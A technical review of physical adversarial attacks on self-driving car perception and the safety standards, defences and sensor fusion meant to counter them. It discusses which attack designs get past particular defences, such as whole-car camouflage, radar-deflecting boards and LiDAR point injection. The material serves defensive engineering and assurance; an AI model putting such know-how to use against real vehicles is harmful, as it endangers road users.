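Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle encounters a car stopped like this on one trip in 10,000, and that its perception fails in one of every 1,000 such encounters. That gives one failure in ten million trips. If an attacker parks a car there with a pattern that fools one automated vehicle in five, every automated vehicle on that road encounters the situation, and on average one in five fails to see the parked car. The original estimate was accurate, but it assumed that the rare situation and the perception failure coincide only by chance.

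One remedy is to give every attack scenario the highest exposure rating. All potentially fatal attacks on a driverless car would then get ASIL D, whether they required a sheet of vinyl or a year of laboratory work, and engineers could no longer use the rating to decide which to address first. TARA avoids this by using feasibility instead of frequency. ISO 21448, a safety standard for systems that can cause harm without any fault, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm (ISO, 2022), whereas in ISO/SAE 21434 risk depends on feasibility and impact.

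Feasibility ratings in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) don't measure how many people want to carry out an attack, so a TARA may overstate the risk if sabotage of robotaxis stays very rare. Field evidence was scarce in 2021, when *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a review by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for two EU bodies, found only theoretical analyses and controlled experiments. It warned that wider deployment could quickly change that. Pavlitska and colleagues keep the safety and security ratings separate, which seems sensible while the frequency of attacks is uncertain and lets engineers design to the stricter rating.

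### Ratings that go out of date

A feasibility rating reflects what attackers can do at the time of the analysis, but a car may stay in use for well over a decade. An example scheme in an annex to ISO/SAE 21434 scores each of the five factors, with more points for a harder attack. Suppose hiding a car with a sticker takes up to six months (17 points), an expert (6), confidential knowledge of the detector (7), easy access to a suitable place (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 31, and a total of 25 or more counts as very low feasibility.

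Then someone publishes code and a printable pattern that works on this detector. The attack now needs up to a week (1), a proficient person (3), public knowledge (0), the same access (1) and the same equipment (0). The total drops to 5, and anything up to 13 counts as high feasibility. The rating has gone from the bottom of the scale to the top, although the car has not changed.

A new paper doesn't always justify such a jump, because published patterns often fail on cars their designers never tested. But it is a reason to test the pattern on the manufacturer's own system and then revise the rating. ISO/SAE 21434 provides for this follow-up through continual monitoring and vulnerability management until the company ends cybersecurity support for the product. Dede and colleagues likewise recommended assessing the security and robustness of AI components throughout their life, rather than once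 during development.

A planned supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, would make outdated ratings easier to spot. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a "targeted attack feasibility", the rating engineers expect once their protective measures are in place. If a team designs for "low" and a new attack raises the rating to "high", the design no longer meets its target. But the concept is only informative, not a requirement, and the supplement (ISO/SAE, *Road vehicles*, 2026) was still a draft in July 2026.

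### What the voluntary standards leave open

The five documents most relevant to this problem are voluntary, although ISO/SAE note that regulatory pressure is making ISO/SAE 21434 a de facto requirement.

| Standard | Edition | What it contributes | What it leaves open on deliberate perception attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | HARA, integrity levels, safety goals | Errors by a system that has no fault |
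| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Analysis of sensor and algorithm shortcomings | Cybersecurity threats, which it excludes |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | August 2021 | TARA, continual vulnerability management | Which technical measures to use, and how robust a perception model must be |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Safety requirements and assurance arguments for AI | Hazard analysis, and detailed criteria for acceptable risk |
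| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | A framework for safety cases for autonomous products | The pass mark, which the developer must choose and justify |

In a sticker attack, the camera and the network both work as designed, so there is no fault of the kind ISO 26262 addresses. ISO 21448 seems a better fit because it covers fault-free systems that misread their surroundings. Its central concept is the *triggering condition*, a circumstance that brings out a weakness in the system. (This is unrelated to the physical trigger of a backdoor.) ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a car ahead.

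ISO 21448 covers a sign that has that effect by chance, but not one that someone has altered to have it, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. For attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities, ISO refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434. The weakness in the algorithm is the same in both cases, so a company with separate safety and security teams has to decide who is responsible for it. Otherwise, each team may assume that the other is. The safety team's work can help against attackers, for instance if it trains the network on dirty, damaged and partly hidden cars, but an attacker will search for patterns far outside that natural variety.

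ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, and note that it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. It does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, ISO explains, AI applications are too diverse and the field moves too fast. That is a fair reason, but it leaves each company to set its own threshold. UL 4600, from the US safety organisation UL, is more explicit about attacks. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it names adversarial vulnerabilities and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Outside the car industry, CEN's draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, *Artificial intelligence*, also names data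 poisoning and adversarial examples.

The current revisions are unlikely to settle the division of responsibility soon. A working draft of the next ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which ISO listed in July 2026, still excludes cybersecurity threats. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, adding guidance and examples without changing the scope. The revision of ISO 26262 is further along, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* reached the ballot stage as a draft international standard in October 2026. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

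### From a sticker to a test

Pavlitska and colleagues develop the sticker scenario up to a safety goal and a choice of treatment. The table below extends it to a test, using invented figures for a driverless car that travels at up to 50 km/h.

| Step | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A crafted input causes a misclassification, and the vehicle behaves unsafely | Paper |
| Hazardous event | The car fails to brake for a stationary car in its lane | Illustration |
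| Threat scenario | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Paper |
| Security rating | High impact, medium feasibility, high risk | Paper |
| Safety rating | C3, because no driver can take over at Level 4 and above | Paper |
| | S3 and E4, which give ASIL D | Illustration |
| Safety goal | Ensure that perception models are robust against adversarial manipulation | Paper |
| Vehicle-level goal | Don't hit a stationary vehicle because a pattern has hidden it from the camera | Illustration |
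| Requirement | Register the stationary car at least 30 metres away in at least 99% of approaches | Illustration |
| Measures | Physical robustness and adversarial training | Paper |
| | A separate LiDAR check for solid objects in the lane | Illustration |
| Test | 299 approaches per pattern without a miss | Illustration |

Unlike the paper's safety goal, which describes a property of the network, the vehicle-level goal describes what the car must avoid. Engineers can therefore meet it through the network, another sensor or the planner. The E4 rating deliberately treats the stationary car as an everyday situation, because an attacker can make it occur often.

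The 30 metres is the stopping distance from 50 km/h under firm braking (about 23 metres) plus a margin. The requirement also has to state which attacks it covers, because otherwise nobody could say when testing was complete. This one covers printed patterns of up to half a square metre on the rear of the stationary car, in dry daylight, designed within four weeks by a team that knows the whole system.

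The 99% figure is the hardest to defend. It allows one in a hundred attacked vehicles to fail to detect the obstacle, which is tolerable only if attacks are rare and someone soon removes the sticker. Testing the car cannot confirm these assumptions about attackers and city streets.

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Whether the network also resists new attacks, and whether a LiDAR check would make up for a failed camera, are separate questions. The requirement depends on the team designing its patterns to defeat these measures, after the measures are in place.

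The 99% requirement determines the number of test runs. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent approaches without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, this falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 runs without a miss support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, for the pattern and conditions tested. Three runs without a miss would rule out only miss rates above 63% at the same confidence. At three minutes a run, 299 runs take about 15 hours on a test track, with a soft dummy car as the target.

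The team would search for the worst patterns in simulation and test the worst few on the track. It would also need runs with an unmarked dummy, to separate the effect of the pattern from ordinary misses. Runs on one afternoon share light and road surface, so they aren't fully independent. Spreading them over several days and angles would make the result stronger.

### Stating the claim in a safety case

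A passed test is one piece of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The counterpart in ISO/SAE 21434 is the *cybersecurity case*, an argument that the remaining security risks are not unreasonable. Both start with a claim and its assumptions, divide the claim into smaller ones, and support each with evidence.

For the sticker, the top claim might be that in daylight on dry city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the car will stop for a stationary vehicle in at least 99% of approaches, even if an attacker has put a printed pattern of up to half a square metre on that vehicle. Two smaller claims, each supported by test results, could be that the camera network still detects the marked vehicle and that LiDAR detects it when the camera doesn't. The top claim can't be that the car is "robust against adversarial attacks", because no finite set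 of tests could support that.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a *defeater*. In an August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO attach "assurance claim points" to an argument's assumptions, inferences and evidence, to show why each deserves confidence. The sticker case could fail at any of them:

- An assumption fails if an attacker wraps the whole car in a printed film, which is far larger than half a square metre.
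- An inference fails if the argument treats camera and LiDAR as independent, and someone finds an object that both sensors miss.
- The evidence fails if the testers used patterns designed for the network before its adversarial training, because an adaptive attacker would design new ones.

One successful attack pattern within the stated limits is more serious than a single bad result in ordinary testing, because an attacker can reuse it against the whole fleet. A software update can also invalidate the safety case without any new attack, if it replaces the network that the engineers tested. ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument while the system is in use, but a fixed schedule is not enough for attacks. The safety case should also list events that trigger a review, such as a new perception model or a published attack on a similar model.

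## Can perception models be made resistant to physical attacks?

Engineers can try to harden a perception model by training it on attacks, by filtering attacks out of the image before the model processes it, or by designing the classifier so that a small patch provably can't change the result. Research on these defences is plentiful, but most of it isn't about vehicles. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 237 papers and count 115 on defences, only 33 of which are specific to autonomous systems. Most of the others come from general computer vision, where researchers usually test defences on collections of photographs.

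### Training on attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss *L* measures how far the network's output for an image *x* is from the correct answer *y*. *Adversarial training* adds an attacker to this process:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

The inner part searches a set *S* of allowed changes for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over the training images (E). The search starts again for every batch of images, because the worst change for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

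This makes training much slower. If each search takes ten steps, and each step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly eleven times as long. Accuracy on normal images usually falls too. Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 paper made this formulation standard, tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 95% with ordinary training to about 87%, and the hardened network still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. The lower accuracy on unaltered images would be hard to accept in a car, since almost every image it processes is unaltered.

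The choice of *S* also limits the protection, because the formula covers only attacks in that set. Training a network on faint changes spread over the whole image does not expose it to bold stickers, and training it on stickers does not expose it to a fully painted car.

### Training for many views

A pattern that fools a model in one photograph often stops working when the camera moves, because changes in distance, angle and light alter the pixels. Attackers deal with this by using *expectation over transformation*, which means evaluating a pattern by its average effect over many simulated views. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) traces the method to Athalye and colleagues (2018).

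Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write *A*(*x*, *p*, τ) for the image a camera records when patch *p* is in scene *x* under conditions τ, such as scale, rotation, viewpoint and illumination. The attacker looks for the patch with the highest average loss over τ. A defender can put the same average inside adversarial training:

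min over θ of E [ max over *p* of E_τ [ *L*(*f*(*A*(*x*, *p*, τ); θ), *y*) ] ]

The network then trains on patches as a car would record them, small and blurred at 50 metres and large and tilted at 5 metres. But a model can perform well on average across these distances and still fail at the one where the car must brake. In the earlier example of a stationary car hidden by a sticker, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop, so a defender should give extra weight to views from just beyond that distance.

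### Finding and removing patches

Another approach cleans the model's input instead of changing the model. Many printed patches contain sharper contrasts between neighbouring pixels than ordinary surfaces, so a filter can find these areas and blur or blank them. Other methods use a network to find the patch. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) mentions one group that taught an object detector to recognise patches and another that trained a separate model to find and remove the adversarial pixels. It also reports that attackers who knew how the defence worked broke many methods of this kind for image classification.

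An adaptive attacker searches for a pattern that both fools the model and gets past the filter. If the filter reacts to sharp contrasts, the attacker looks for a smooth pattern, which may be just as effective. Attackers have their own reasons to avoid the noisy patches that such a filter detects. Zhu and colleagues penalise contrast between neighbouring pixels to make their patches work better in print. When they removed this penalty, the attack became weaker on two of the three detectors they tested. On Faster R-CNN, the detection score under attack rose from 29% to 38%.

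Simple filters can make a physical attack more effective. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a camouflage that covers a whole car. They measured detection by average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct, and is 1 for a perfect model. In simulation, the camouflage cut one model's score from 0.618 to 0.191. The researchers then tried three filters that the camouflage had not been adapted to, each at three strengths: blurring the image, blurring the model's internal features and compressing the image as a JPEG. In eight of the nine settings, the model detected the camouflaged car less well than with no filter. Only the strongest image blur helped, raising the score to 0.283.

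Removal can also delete something the car needs. A filter that blanks suspicious areas might blank a real sign with graffiti on it or a pedestrian in a boldly patterned coat, and an attacker could try to cause such an error deliberately.

### A guarantee by masking

Certified defences aim to prove that a model will withstand every attack of a defined kind. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the image with blank masks, placed so that at least one hides the attacker's whole patch, wherever it is.

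Suppose someone has put a patch on a stop sign that makes a classifier read "speed limit". The defence works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer. Here they don't, because the mask that hides the patch brings back "stop" while most of the others still give "speed limit".
2. It takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, the defence outputs it. If it changes, the defence discards that answer.
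3. If no minority answer survives, the defence outputs the majority answer.

When the first mask hides the patch, adding a second doesn't change the answer "stop", so the defence keeps it. If another first mask leaves part of the patch visible and gives "yield", one of the second masks will hide the patch and give "stop". The answers then disagree, so the defence discards "yield". The defence can't return a wrong majority answer either, because it would have accepted the correct minority answer in the second round.

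This defence relies on what Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness, which means the classifier must give the right answer on the clean image under every possible pair of masks. Engineers can check this without designing an attack. If the condition holds for an image, no patch within the assumed limits can change the result, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence.

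The default setting uses 36 masks, in a six-by-six grid of positions. Certifying one image takes 666 predictions, 36 with a single mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two different masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses the same check for sign classifiers trained on masked images. This training preserves the guarantee because it changes neither the two rounds nor the check.

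### What the certificate covers

On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best version of PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same model without the defence. It certified 62.1% of the images against one square patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy under attack therefore cannot fall below 62.1%, whatever the patch's pattern, as long as the patch stays within those limits.

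The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the defender estimated in advance. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, the paper's formula gives masks 64 pixels wide, each covering about 8% of the image. Larger patches require larger masks, which hide more of the object. With masks sized for a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image, the certified share drops to 20.5%.

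The shape and number of patches also matter. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% of the images against one patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Certification also takes longer with two patches, because it has to check every combination of up to four masks. With the same 36 masks, that would require 66,711 predictions per image instead of 666.

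This method works poorly for some traffic signs. A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign differ in one digit. If a pair of masks can cover that digit, the masked image does not show which limit applies, and training cannot make the classifier reliably correct. A stop sign is easier to classify because its shape and colour remain visible around the masks.

The certificate also applies only to labelled test images, because the check needs the correct answer. Images recorded on the road have no labels, so the car can't use this check to establish that the current frame is safe. The certified share of the test set is an estimate of how the defence will perform on the road, and it is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble what the car's cameras record. *MRCert* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a masking method that can certify images after deployment, when they already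 contain a patch.

### From classifying a picture to finding a car

A driving system has to locate objects, not just label a whole image as a classifier does. ObjectSeeker extends masking to this task to defend against attacks that hide objects. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blanks each side of each line in turn, which produces 120 masked images. Some lines miss the patch, whatever its size or shape, and blanking the side that contains the patch removes it completely. The defence runs an ordinary detector on the original and all 120 masked images, then merges duplicate bounding boxes.

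Xiang and colleagues tested it on KITTI, a dataset of images recorded from a car. Normal detection hardly suffered, with average precision falling from 93.2% to 92.9%. With a square patch covering 1% of the image, the share of objects that the defence provably detects depended on where the patch was:

| Position of the patch | Objects certified |
|---|---|
| Well away from the object | 82.3% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% |
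| Anywhere, including on the object | 10.3% |

An attacker who wants to hide a parked car would put the sticker on that car, so the relevant figure is 10.3%. Even for this figure, an object counts as detected if a box with the right label overlaps any part of it, which may not be enough to plan a path around it.

In another respect the figure is too pessimistic. For a camera with a 90-degree view and a 16:9 frame, 1% of the image corresponds to about 20 square metres at a distance of 30 metres, enough to hide a whole car. A sticker of half a square metre would fill only about 0.025% of the image at that distance. A certificate for a driving system should therefore be based on the sticker's physical size, converted to its size in the image at each distance. Such a certificate would probably cover many more objects, but the KITTI result can't show how many.

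ObjectSeeker's guarantee does not cover false objects. The defence keeps every box from the original image and adds boxes from the masked images, so if the detector reports a car that does not exist, the false detection remains. This gap is serious because a car that stores detected signs in memory can be easier to fool with a false sign than by hiding a real one.

### How much time does a car have?

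Certifying an image requires all 666 predictions, which engineers can run before release. At the speeds reported for PatchCleanser, certifying a test set of 10,000 images would take at most about 35 hours on one graphics processor. In the car, the defence needs only the 36 single-mask predictions when they all agree, and up to all 666 when they don't.

A camera running at 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each frame. With 36 masks, the defence must make 720 predictions a second for one camera in the best case and 13,320 in the worst. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image with that many masks, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9.3 metres. If this delay adds to the half-second reaction time assumed earlier, the stopping distance grows from 23 to about 32 metres, and the car no longer meets the 30-metre requirement in the sticker example.

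Using fewer masks makes the defence faster but weaker. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3% of images instead of 62.2%. ObjectSeeker reached 25 frames a second for a single video stream, but only with eight graphics processors, smaller images and 40 masked images instead of 120. Newer processors are faster than those in the experiments. *PatchCURE* (2023) also reduces computation by applying masks to a model's intermediate results, so the early layers don't have to run again for each mask. But the computer in a car with 13 cameras also has many other tasks to run.

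Running the defence on only some frames, as both of Xiang's papers suggest, makes more sense for signs than for pedestrians. A sign doesn't move, and a car that stores signs in memory may need to read it correctly only once. A car travelling at 50 km/h and running the defence twice a second would check the sign every seven metres. A child, however, can step into the road between two checks. An attacker may also benefit from slowing the defence down, since a patch that causes disagreement in the first round triggers the slower second round just when the car needs a result.

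### Three recent attacks

Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 challenge these defences in different ways. *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates work on digital images from work in simulators and in the real world. This distinction matters here because only one of the three attacks below has a success rate measured in a physical trial. All the results in the table are model errors, and none shows what a vehicle would do.

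| Attack | Digital images or simulation | Physical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patch designed to work on several detectors | Average precision of 28%, compared with 54% for a plain grey patch | Example pictures, no success rate |
| Camouflage covering a whole car | Average precision falls from 0.618 to 0.191 on the model it targets | 42% to 64% of detections lost, depending on the model |
| Road picture that looks like a car from one viewpoint | A false car in every frame at about 7 metres, in clear weather | None |

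Zhu and colleagues optimised their patch on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, continually adjusting the weight given to each. They then tested it on a third, SSD, which they had not used in the design. On photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, SSD's average precision was 32% with the optimised patch and 57% with the grey patch. Keeping a car's model secret is therefore weaker protection than it might seem, although the researchers tested only public detectors. Most patterns in the earlier rooftop tests failed on production cars, so this patch might not work on them either.

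The paper didn't test any defence, but the attack's design suggests that certified defences might struggle against it. The patch sits at the centre of the object, where ObjectSeeker's guarantee is weakest. The method also puts a patch on every object the detectors find, so an image with several objects has several patches, which violates the assumption of a single patch.

### Camouflage for a whole car

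The camouflage by Lyu and colleagues targets models that combine images from six cameras into a *bird's-eye view*, a map-like grid of the surroundings seen from above. Extra cameras help little if the pattern covers every side of the camouflaged car. In simulation, the camouflage also worked on models it had not been designed for. One model's average precision fell from 0.721 to 0.285, and another's fell from 0.514 to 0.381.

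For the physical trial, the researchers printed the camouflage, stuck it on a full-size Audi and recorded it with six cameras, collecting 150 samples from various distances and angles. Across four models, between 42% and 64% of the cars detected in normal paint went undetected in camouflage. With an older camouflage designed against single-camera detectors, 29% to 43% went undetected. The researchers didn't test a harmless but equally unusual pattern, so the trial can't separate the effect of the optimisation from that of unusual paint. The test also counted a car as missed if the predicted box overlapped it too little, although a misplaced box might still make a vehicle brake.

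Masking can't help much when the pattern covers the whole car, because a mask that hides the pattern also hides the car. Xiang and colleagues explicitly exclude patches that cover an entire object.

Adversarial training looks more promising at first. In an appendix, Lyu and colleagues retrained their models on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car, recorded with different camera settings from those used in the test. The results for five of the eight models show how much the outcomes varied. The scores are average precision for the three BEVFormer models and, for the other two, the overlap between the predicted and actual areas occupied by vehicles.

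| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |

The first model recovered almost completely, but BEVFormer-small regained less than half of what it had lost, and BEVFormer-tiny about a quarter. After retraining, Lift-Splat-Shoot performed better on the camouflaged car than it originally had on the normal one. More practice with simulated images probably explains this, since the models had first learned from real photographs and had adapted to the simulator with only 500 samples. Resistance to the pattern can't explain a gain beyond the original performance. Retraining on 500 more pictures of a normally painted car would have shown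 how much of the recovery came from the extra practice, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't report how well the retrained models detect normal cars.

The larger problem is that the models were trained and tested on the same camouflage. The experiment did the outer step of the min-max formula once and left out the inner one. Designing the camouflage took about 20 hours on a powerful processor, so repeating the search for every training batch is infeasible, and even ten rounds would take about 200 hours. An attacker would need only one more 20-hour search against the retrained model. Until someone runs that search, the result shows only that a model can learn to recognise a known pattern, which is useful once an attack is public but doesn't establish resistance to the next one.

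### A picture that works from one place

Shuvo and Hossain use the technique of pavement artists who paint a hole or staircase that looks real from one spot. Their road picture looks distorted from most directions, but looks like another car from the height and position of an approaching car's camera. They tested it only in the CARLA simulator, against four detectors that were not used to design it. Between 3 and 9 metres away, a false car was reported in about 71% of frames in clear weather and 56% in rain.

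The short range limits the attack but also leaves too little time to stop, since a car at 30 mph covers the last 8 metres in 0.6 seconds. The likely harm is therefore sudden braking on a clear road with traffic behind, though the researchers assumed this braking and didn't measure it. A tracker that waits for four consecutive detections would need 0.2 seconds at 20 frames a second, so it could still accept the false car before the vehicle reached it.

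Shuvo and Hossain argue that adversarial training can't cover every possible geometry of such pictures, though they ran no experiment to show it. A more basic difficulty is that a model trained to reject this picture might also reject real cars, because the detector's internal features for the two were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.97. Other attacks exploit a difference between what a model detects and what a person would see, which training can in principle remove. Masking also fails to separate the picture from a real car, because a half-covered picture of a car still looks like a half-covered car. The useful evidence lies outside the single frame, since the picture is still a distorted smear from farther away and a depth sensor would find only flat road.

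## Does combining several sensors stop attacks?

The argument for sensor fusion as a defence is that, to fool the whole vehicle, an attacker has to make sensors that work on different physics give the same false reading about the same place at the same time. A picture on the road surface can look like a car to a camera, but a LiDAR measures flat tarmac. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly its shape, so the LiDAR still detects something solid. A laser that adds false LiDAR points doesn't put a matching car in the camera image.

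*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states the assumption behind using sensor fusion as a defence. If an attacker can't reach every sensor at once, some fusion algorithm could always rely on the remaining sensors. This only means that a suitable algorithm could exist, and the one running in the car still has to identify which sensor is right.

### How much does a second sensor help?

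Suppose an attack hides an obstacle from the camera in 10% of frames and from the LiDAR in 10% of frames. If the two failures are independent, both sensors miss it in only 1% of frames. More generally, if each sensor fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two sensors each fail with probability *p* = 10%, a correlation of 0.5 between their failures raises the joint failure rate from 1% to 5.5%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, so the second sensor adds nothing. Independence also helps much less when the individual failure rates are high. Two sensors that each fail 90% of the time will both fail 81% of the time, even if their failures are independent.

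Fusion works well against crude attacks. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in which fake LiDAR points were inserted into recorded driving scenes without regard to the camera images. Three of the four fusion models tested this way detected the fake object as real less than about 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

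### One object, several sensors

An object's shape affects both the pixels in a camera image and the points in a LiDAR scan, so Cao and colleagues searched for shapes that both detectors would miss, starting from ordinary objects such as a traffic cone. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the fusion algorithm. On recorded scenes, their objects evaded the fusion software of two open-source driving stacks, Apollo and Autoware, more than 91% of the time. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but did not hit a normal cone in any run.

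The evidence from physical tests is more limited. A 3D-printed object went undetected by a vehicle-mounted LiDAR in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers tested camera and LiDAR together only in a miniature set-up, where the object went undetected by both in 85% to 90% of positions.

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) also targeted radar, testing their attack on a full-size car. Earlier radar attacks transmitted false signals, which required timing accurate to less than a nanosecond or a transmitter at a fixed angle and distance. This team instead used cardboard with metal foil that deflects the radar's signal away from the receiver. A colour patch on the same board misleads the camera, and the board's position disturbs the LiDAR detector.

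Two drones held two such boards, with a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre, near a Honda sedan. The test car approached the sedan from 30 metres away to 5 metres away in two locations. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's detector found the sedan.

| Sensor | Without the boards | With the boards |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
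| At least one of the three | 100% | 10% |

The rule in the last row favours the defender most, because a detection by any one sensor counts. The attack still hid the sedan in 90% of frames. Multiplying the three sensors' failure rates gives almost the same figure, 89%, so the sensors may well have failed independently from one frame to the next. The redundancy failed because the boards made each sensor miss the sedan nearly all the time.

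Distance matters here, as it does for sign attacks. No sensor detected the sedan from more than 15 metres away, and a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop. When the researchers passed the perception results to Apollo's planner, the car stopped 8 metres short of the sedan without the boards, but hit it in both locations with them. The attack didn't need drones. With the boards disguised as a poster and part of a roof sign on the target car, detection rates fell to 6% for LiDAR, 1% for the camera and zero for radar.

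This is the strongest physical result against fusion, but the conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers knew the whole system, chose the road and the target car, and optimised the boards for that scene. In simulated attacks on 100 recorded scenes, boards in optimised positions hid the car 94% of the time, compared with 1% for boards in random positions. Retraining the perception models to depend less on the critical positions cut the attack's success rate from 94% to about 50%, which is still far from safe.

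The result also exposes a gap in the earlier sticker requirement, which covers printed patterns of up to half a square metre and relies on LiDAR as a backup. The two boards are half that size, and the requirement excludes them only because of their material and position. An attacker has no reason to keep to either limit.

### When one sensor is enough

An attacker may not need to fool every sensor. Hallyburton and colleagues showed this with the *frustum attack*, which works because a single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. The same outline in an image could be a car at 20 metres or a larger object at 40. The possible positions form a frustum (a pyramid with its top cut off) that extends from the camera through the car and beyond. If an attacker adds LiDAR points inside that region, they appear consistent with the camera image, which shows a car in that direction.

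The researchers simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, four of which fuse camera and LiDAR. For nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false detection. They tried many combinations on each car and counted it as attackable if one worked, so this isn't an ordinary attack success rate. Someone at the roadside would get fewer attempts. However, the attack needed no knowledge of the detector, and on average a few dozen points or fewer were enough.

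The attack can also affect driving. In one simulated motorway scene, five frames of false points over one second made the tracker calculate that the car ahead was speeding away, although the gap had not changed. A cruise control using this result would accelerate towards the car. In another test, on recorded simulator data, false points made Apollo brake hard and stop in its lane. The physical demonstration showed only that a laser could place the points at chosen distances. The laser and the target LiDAR were both stationary, and the LiDAR was a 2016 model.

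Some fusion models are easier to fool because they rely mostly on one sensor. Zhu, Miao and colleagues estimated each sensor's influence by attacking one at a time and measuring the change in the final confidence score. In a system that merges each sensor's separate detections, the three sensors had similar influence (37% for LiDAR, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar). But in BEVFusion, which merges learned features from camera and LiDAR, LiDAR accounted for 81% of the influence. In RRPN, which uses radar to choose which parts of the image to analyse, radar accounted for 99%. If the radar misses an object, the system may never analyse that part of the image.

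*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports that patches aimed only at the camera reduced the average precision of five camera-LiDAR models from 0.824 to 0.353. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) attacked only the LiDAR data, hiding a car by adding points above it. In both cases the other sensor still had correct data, but the fusion model didn't use it properly.

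Work on radar is less advanced. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) tested five fusion algorithms against eight camera attacks and three radar attacks, and found no earlier systematic evaluation of camera-radar fusion under attack.

### A phantom pedestrian that may not have tested fusion

In their April 2026 systematization, Khan, Islam and Hasan propose an attack in which an infrared laser projects a false pedestrian for the camera while a second device injects matching points into the LiDAR. They simulated the attack, without building either device, by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and adding a cluster of artificial points at the corresponding place in the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They conclude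 that fusion is likely to accept a false object that appears consistently across sensors.

Khan, Islam and Hasan call their detector a "PointPillars fusion model", but the standard version of PointPillars has no image input. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *PointPillars* as a LiDAR-only detector, and Hallyburton and colleagues also list it as one. If Khan, Islam and Hasan used the standard version, the pasted pedestrian had no effect on the result, and the 0.74 shows only that a LiDAR detector reports a pedestrian when it receives pedestrian-shaped points, which researchers already knew.

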